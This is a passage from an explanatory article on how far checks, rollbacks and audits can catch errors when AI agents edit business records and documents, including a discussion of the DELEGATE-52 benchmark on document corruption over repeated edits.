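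The sender has to keep retrying with the same key until it gets an answer. If the connection never recovers, the sender cannot determine what happened.

On the sender's side, Mnemosyne helps prevent duplicate payments by tying its own key to the obligation being paid. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, an agent tries to pay a $250 hotel deposit again by giving the payment service a new key. The gate blocks the payment because the deposit is already paid or waiting in the outbox. But the outbox records only an intention to pay, so the payment service still determines whether a repeated request takes the money twice. Chang and Geng didn't test this.

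### What each guarantee requires

Every row below also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the artifact and can't delete the logs or backups.

| Guarantee | Artifact | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the changes take effect or none does | Database table | All the changes are in one transaction, and no command commits it early | Colleagues wait to edit the changed rows |
| Readers get the whole old version or the whole new one | Single file or workbook | The software flushes the new file to disk before renaming it | Rewriting the whole file |
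| Nobody's work is overwritten | File, workbook or database row | Every writer checks the version and saves in a single step | Redoing the work when the check fails |
| A rollback restores the earlier state | Files and running programs | The checkpoint includes everything the task changed | From about 11 milliseconds to 1 second per checkpoint in the systems tested |
| The edit stays within the request | Document or workbook | The contract describes the request correctly | Writing the contract, and sometimes rejecting correct work |
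| Committed changes meet the declared constraints | Records behind a gate | The constraints cover the error, and the gate applies them correctly | 5.2% to 6.6% of throughput in Chang and Geng's test, plus writing the constraints |
| Nothing goes out before the task passes its checks | Email or payment | Every effect has the right class | A delay, plus 7.7 microseconds per step in Mohammadi and colleagues' test |
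| The system can recover the state behind each output | Email or payment | The log holds every input and model reply that the output depends on | Waiting for the log before each release |
| A repeated request takes effect only once | Email or payment | The sender reuses the key, and the service saves it together with the effect | Support from the service, and storage for the keys |

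## Which failures pass every check?

A company could meet every assumption in the table above and still send a customer the wrong quote. Sometimes the check reads too little of the data. Sometimes only information from outside the company's records can reveal the error. And sometimes the records contain the evidence, but nobody makes the comparison that would expose the error.

### When a right run and a wrong run look the same

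Chen and colleagues, who designed Cordon, give a short formal argument for why some errors are beyond a check's reach. Let *H* be the history of a run: everything the agent reads, every tool call and result, every approval and effect. A check *M* works with only part of this history, or a summary of it, written π<sub>M</sub>(*H*). Two histories *H* and *H*′ are indistinguishable to *M* when

π<sub>M</sub>(*H*) = π<sub>M</sub>(*H*′)

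If *H* broke the rules and *H*′ didn't, *M* can't reliably decide which one to let through.

For example, swapping two products' prices leaves the row count and total unchanged, so a deterministic check that reads only those figures must accept both the correct run and the swapped one, or reject both. Randomizing the check doesn't help. If it accepts those figures with probability *q*, it passes the wrong run with probability *q* and blocks the right one with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. A more capable model given only those two figures would face the same limit.

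A check can catch more errors if it receives more information. The row-by-row query catches the swap because it also reads each product's old price. Chen and colleagues, who built RevGuard, point out that a version number reveals a lost update, while the instruction, the patch and the compiler's output do not. If a check receives everything *M* receives and more, any two histories that look the same to it also look the same to *M*. Extra information can therefore shrink the set of undetectable errors, and never enlarges it.

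Even a check that read the whole history would miss some errors. In Cordon's model, whether an effect is permissible depends on the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Software can store the authority and the policy, but it can only infer the intent from the user's words. If those words have two meanings, two runs can have identical events and one can still be wrong. Cordon acknowledges this limit and doesn't promise "complete semantic correctness".

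The price job can go wrong in all of these ways:

| Error | Where the missing information is | Why the error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent raises list prices, but the manager meant net prices | In the manager's head | It takes outside information to detect |
| The database has the wrong discount, and the agent copies it | In a signed contract | It takes outside information to detect, unless the contract is on file |
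| One price is $4 too high, within the allowance for rounding | In the old prices | A check of the total doesn't read them |
| Product descriptions lose a little content every week | In the first version | Nobody compares the latest version with it |
| Customers can briefly open a file of profit margins | In the access log, if there is one | A check of the final files doesn't read it |
| A wrong price goes unnoticed until others have used it | In the records all along | Nobody looked |

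### Mistakes that the edit and its checks share

Suppose the products table has one column for the list price shown in the catalogue and another for the net price dealers pay. Product 812 has a list price of $100.00 and a net price of $80.00. The sales manager wants dealers to pay 3% more, but asks only for "a 3% price rise", and the agent raises the list price to $103.00.

The colleague who wrote the row-by-row check read the request the same way the agent did, so all 1,000 list prices pass. The check for changes outside the request also passes, because the net prices haven't changed. Both checks would have rejected the edit the manager wanted.

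The mistake might show up in the quote. If the quote uses net prices, its total stays at $1,710.00 after the refresh, and the manager may well ask why. So it helps to predict a consequence of the job, such as what one dealer will pay, as well as to check the edit.

An incorrect source value is harder to notice. Suppose a customer's contract specifies a 6% discount, but someone typed 5% into the database last year. The agent copies the 5%, the quote matches the database, and the customer pays $18.54 too much. Comparing the quote with the sales system won't reveal the error if that system takes its discounts from the same database. Comparing the quote with the contract would reveal it, and software could do this if the company has a scan of the contract.

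Like RevGuard's contracts, a check for unrequested changes doesn't detect a necessary change that the agent left out. For example, it would pass a cover letter that still states an old price. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of edits to scientific papers, therefore gives separate scores for sentences that state the changed fact, sentences that depend on it, and sentences that must stay the same. This requires someone to label every sentence beforehand, which is reasonable for a benchmark but probably too much work for a single quote.

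### Values that look right

A plausible wrong value is hard to catch when no formula can calculate the right one. An agent correcting 300 addresses might change "Mil Lane" to "Hill Lane" when the customer lives on Mill Lane. If both streets are in the same town and share a postcode, the wrong address passes the checks. An old invoice might reveal the error, but only if someone compares it with the new address.

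An output can pass checks on its form even when its meaning is reversed. *ReFigBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. In one case, GPT-5.5 reproduced the boxes, text and connectors but pointed nearly every arrow backwards, so the slide showed the opposite of the published computation. The slide passed a test for pasted-in images and earned 22 of 25 points for editability, but scored 10 of 30 on a separate measure of the figure's meaning.

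*PatchWrite* (2026) shows how often a repair can pass its checks without fixing the fault. Its model makes small repairs to AI-written papers, and software accepts a repair only if the paper still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. In a trial of 192 jobs, 84.9% of the accepted repairs also passed a stricter test of whether the fault was gone. That test caught the other 15% or so, which the ordinary checks had missed because they didn't test for those errors.

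### Small losses that add up

Suppose an agent tidies a company's product descriptions every week, and software rejects any version that has lost more than 2% of the previous week's content. If the agent loses 1.4% each time, every version passes. After 20 weeks, about 75% of the original content is left (0.986<sup>20</sup>).

Comparing each version with the first would catch this in the second week, when the combined loss reaches 2.8%. But people also change descriptions on purpose, so the software would need a record of approved changes to distinguish intended edits from losses.

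*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured losses over 20 edits. The best models lost about as much as in this example, but mostly in a few large failures.

### DELEGATE-52

Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including program code, accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. Testing an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided writing hundreds of answers by pairing each edit with its reverse:

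1. A model receives a real document and an instruction, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the previous one, the model receives its own output and the opposite instruction, to merge the files into one ledger in date order.
3. Software compares the result with the original ledger. If the model has made no mistakes, they match.
4. The next pair of edits starts from whatever the model produced. Ten pairs make 20 edits.

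The software compares meaning rather than wording, with separate rules for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't. The original documents contained 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also received related material that it didn't need.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows how much content the best three preserved, with the older GPT-4o for comparison. A severe failure is a pair of edits that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

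| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python code was the exception, since 17 of the models preserved at least 98% of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved that much in only 11 of the 52 fields.

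Severe failures caused about 80% of the total loss, while many of the other pairs of edits were nearly perfect. A 2% limit would easily catch a 10-point drop, but the drop is easy to measure here only because the document should come back unchanged. An ordinary edit should change the document, so someone has to work out which changes are damage.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly corrupted it without deleting it. A row count would therefore miss much of the damage done by the strongest models.

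Results were worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents with 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those with 10,000. Removing the unneeded material raised GPT-5.4's main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Scores after a few edits also predicted later scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

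In a separate test, four OpenAI models scored six points lower on average with tools for reading files, writing files and running code than without them. GPT-5.4 fell by about three points, to 68.3%.

Laban and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose check could replace their specialised ones. They compared measures of changed text, measures of similar meaning, and models acting as judges. Some damage is obvious because the document has shrunk, so they looked separately at documents whose length had stayed within 20% of the original. On these, the best method, GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained only about 22% of the variance in the specialised scores, compared with about 40% implied by its correlation on the full sample. Model judges tended to be too generous because a damaged document can still look much like the original. These figures treat the specialised score as the truth, so a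 flaw in that score would count against the judge.

### How far the results apply

The test with tools drew the most criticism. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it all back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Coding agents usually have a command that replaces only the relevant text. The tested models could have done the same by running Python, but even GPT-5.4 wrote the files out directly about half the time.

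Others in the Hacker News thread disagreed about how much this mattered. One, who builds coding tools, doubted that replacing text was more accurate than rewriting a whole file. Another noted that the study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether a person would do better. None of them reported a controlled comparison. Still, the criticism of the tools seems fair, and Laban and colleagues call the setup basic.

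Microsoft's later note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, and the note doesn't include figures for how much the checks and tools help.

The method can also miss errors, because a mistake affects the score only if the reverse edit doesn't cancel it out. If an agent misreads 3% as 30% in both directions, every price comes back correct. A model that ignored both instructions would also score 100%. To see how often models did this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them, and only part in 16.7%. The partial attempts may have made some scores too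 high.

The models are from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably preserve more. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But *DocOps* (2026), a later test of document editing, found that performance declined substantially when agents had to keep track of a document over more steps. On SlopCodeBench, which tests how code deteriorates as AI keeps working on it, GPT-6 Astra solved only about 16% of the stages by the strictest measure, according to Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*. Neither test measures lost content as DELEGATE-52 does, but both suggest that long jobs remain harder than short ones.

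### Information that someone has already read

Suppose the agent saves a workbook containing the company's profit margins to a folder shared with customers, then moves it out ten minutes later. The folder looks the same as before, so a check of the final files passes even if a customer opened the workbook.

An access log would record the opening, so the two cases could be told apart. It wouldn't record whether the customer photographed the screen, and a rollback can't undo the customer's knowledge of the margins.

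The agent itself could also read data it shouldn't. If it opens a salary file while searching for the price list, the salaries become part of its conversation and could influence a later email. Returning the conversation to an earlier point would remove them, but not any copies the agent has already made elsewhere. It's safer to keep the agent from opening the file.

### Which extra checks are worth paying for

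The best defence against a false value is to check it against an independent source. A company can use signed contracts to correct its customer database, but not a report generated from that database, because the report would repeat the same errors. Reading every contract takes a lot of work, so the company might begin with its largest customers.

A separately written check helps most when its writer and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose each misreads one request in 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misread the same request about once in 400 requests. But ambiguous requests can mislead both in the same way, so the rate of shared mistakes could be close to one in 20.

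Asking the manager for an example may therefore be more useful than writing a second check. The software could prompt the manager for the price a dealer should pay for product 812 after the change. The manager would answer $82.40, and the agent's $80.00 would fail.

**Round-trip tests** work best for changes that should lose no information, such as splitting a ledger or converting a file. Ordinary code should reverse the change if possible, because a model could add errors. For the price rise, code can divide each new price by 1.03 and round to the cent, which recovers every old price exactly. But this test uses the same formula as the row-by-row check, so it would repeat the same misunderstanding.

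Sampled audits take little effort, and a tired reviewer may check each price more carefully when there are 50 than when there are 1,000. But they often miss rare errors. If 10 of the 1,000 prices are wrong, checking 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 260. If only one price is wrong, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it.

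Auditing whole jobs is a better way to learn whether an agent is reliable enough for a type of work. If 38% of its runs contain a severe failure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in DELEGATE-52, a thorough audit of five runs has about a 91% chance of finding at least one such failure. Finding one could persuade the company to stop using the agent for this work, but it wouldn't reveal the errors in the runs that nobody audited.

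### When others have built on the mistake

People can also discover an error after colleagues have worked with the wrong data for weeks. Suppose that on Monday someone approves the agent's 3% price rise and its cut in one customer's discount from 5% to 4%. The quote total becomes $1,779.84. Three weeks later, the customer points out that nobody agreed to the lower discount. By then, colleagues have added 30 products and prepared 200 other quotes.

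Restoring Monday morning's version would fix the discount but discard the price rise and three weeks of good work. Selective undo would remove only the discount change and recalculate whatever depends on it. The quote total would become $1,761.30, which may not appear in any saved version.

Git's `revert` command does part of this for text. It applies the opposite of one old commit to the current files, but if someone has since edited the same lines, they have to settle the conflict by hand. It also doesn't update anything that depended on the old text. A fuller procedure for the discount would be:

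1. Find the change, and use the record of which results came from which data to list everything that depends on it.
2. Restore the 5% discount, but only if nobody has deliberately changed it since.
3. Recalculate the formulas and rerun any pipelines that used the discount.
4. Give a person the list of things that software can't recalculate, such as totals that someone typed by hand, decisions based on the old figure, and quotes that customers have already accepted.

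How well agents can do this is an open question. Wu and Wu propose a test in which an agent removes one approved change, keeps another and updates whatever depends on them, but their published results don't include that test.

Selective undo also needs a record that lasts until someone notices the error. The developer with the duplicated cloud services found out after six months, whereas Claude Code deletes its snapshots by default after about 30 days. Full copies of everything may be too expensive to keep for years, but a list of changed values isn't. For 1,000 prices, the old value, new value, date and reason would fit in well under a megabyte. The company should record the price rise and the discount change as separate entries, so that someone can undo either one without first separating them.
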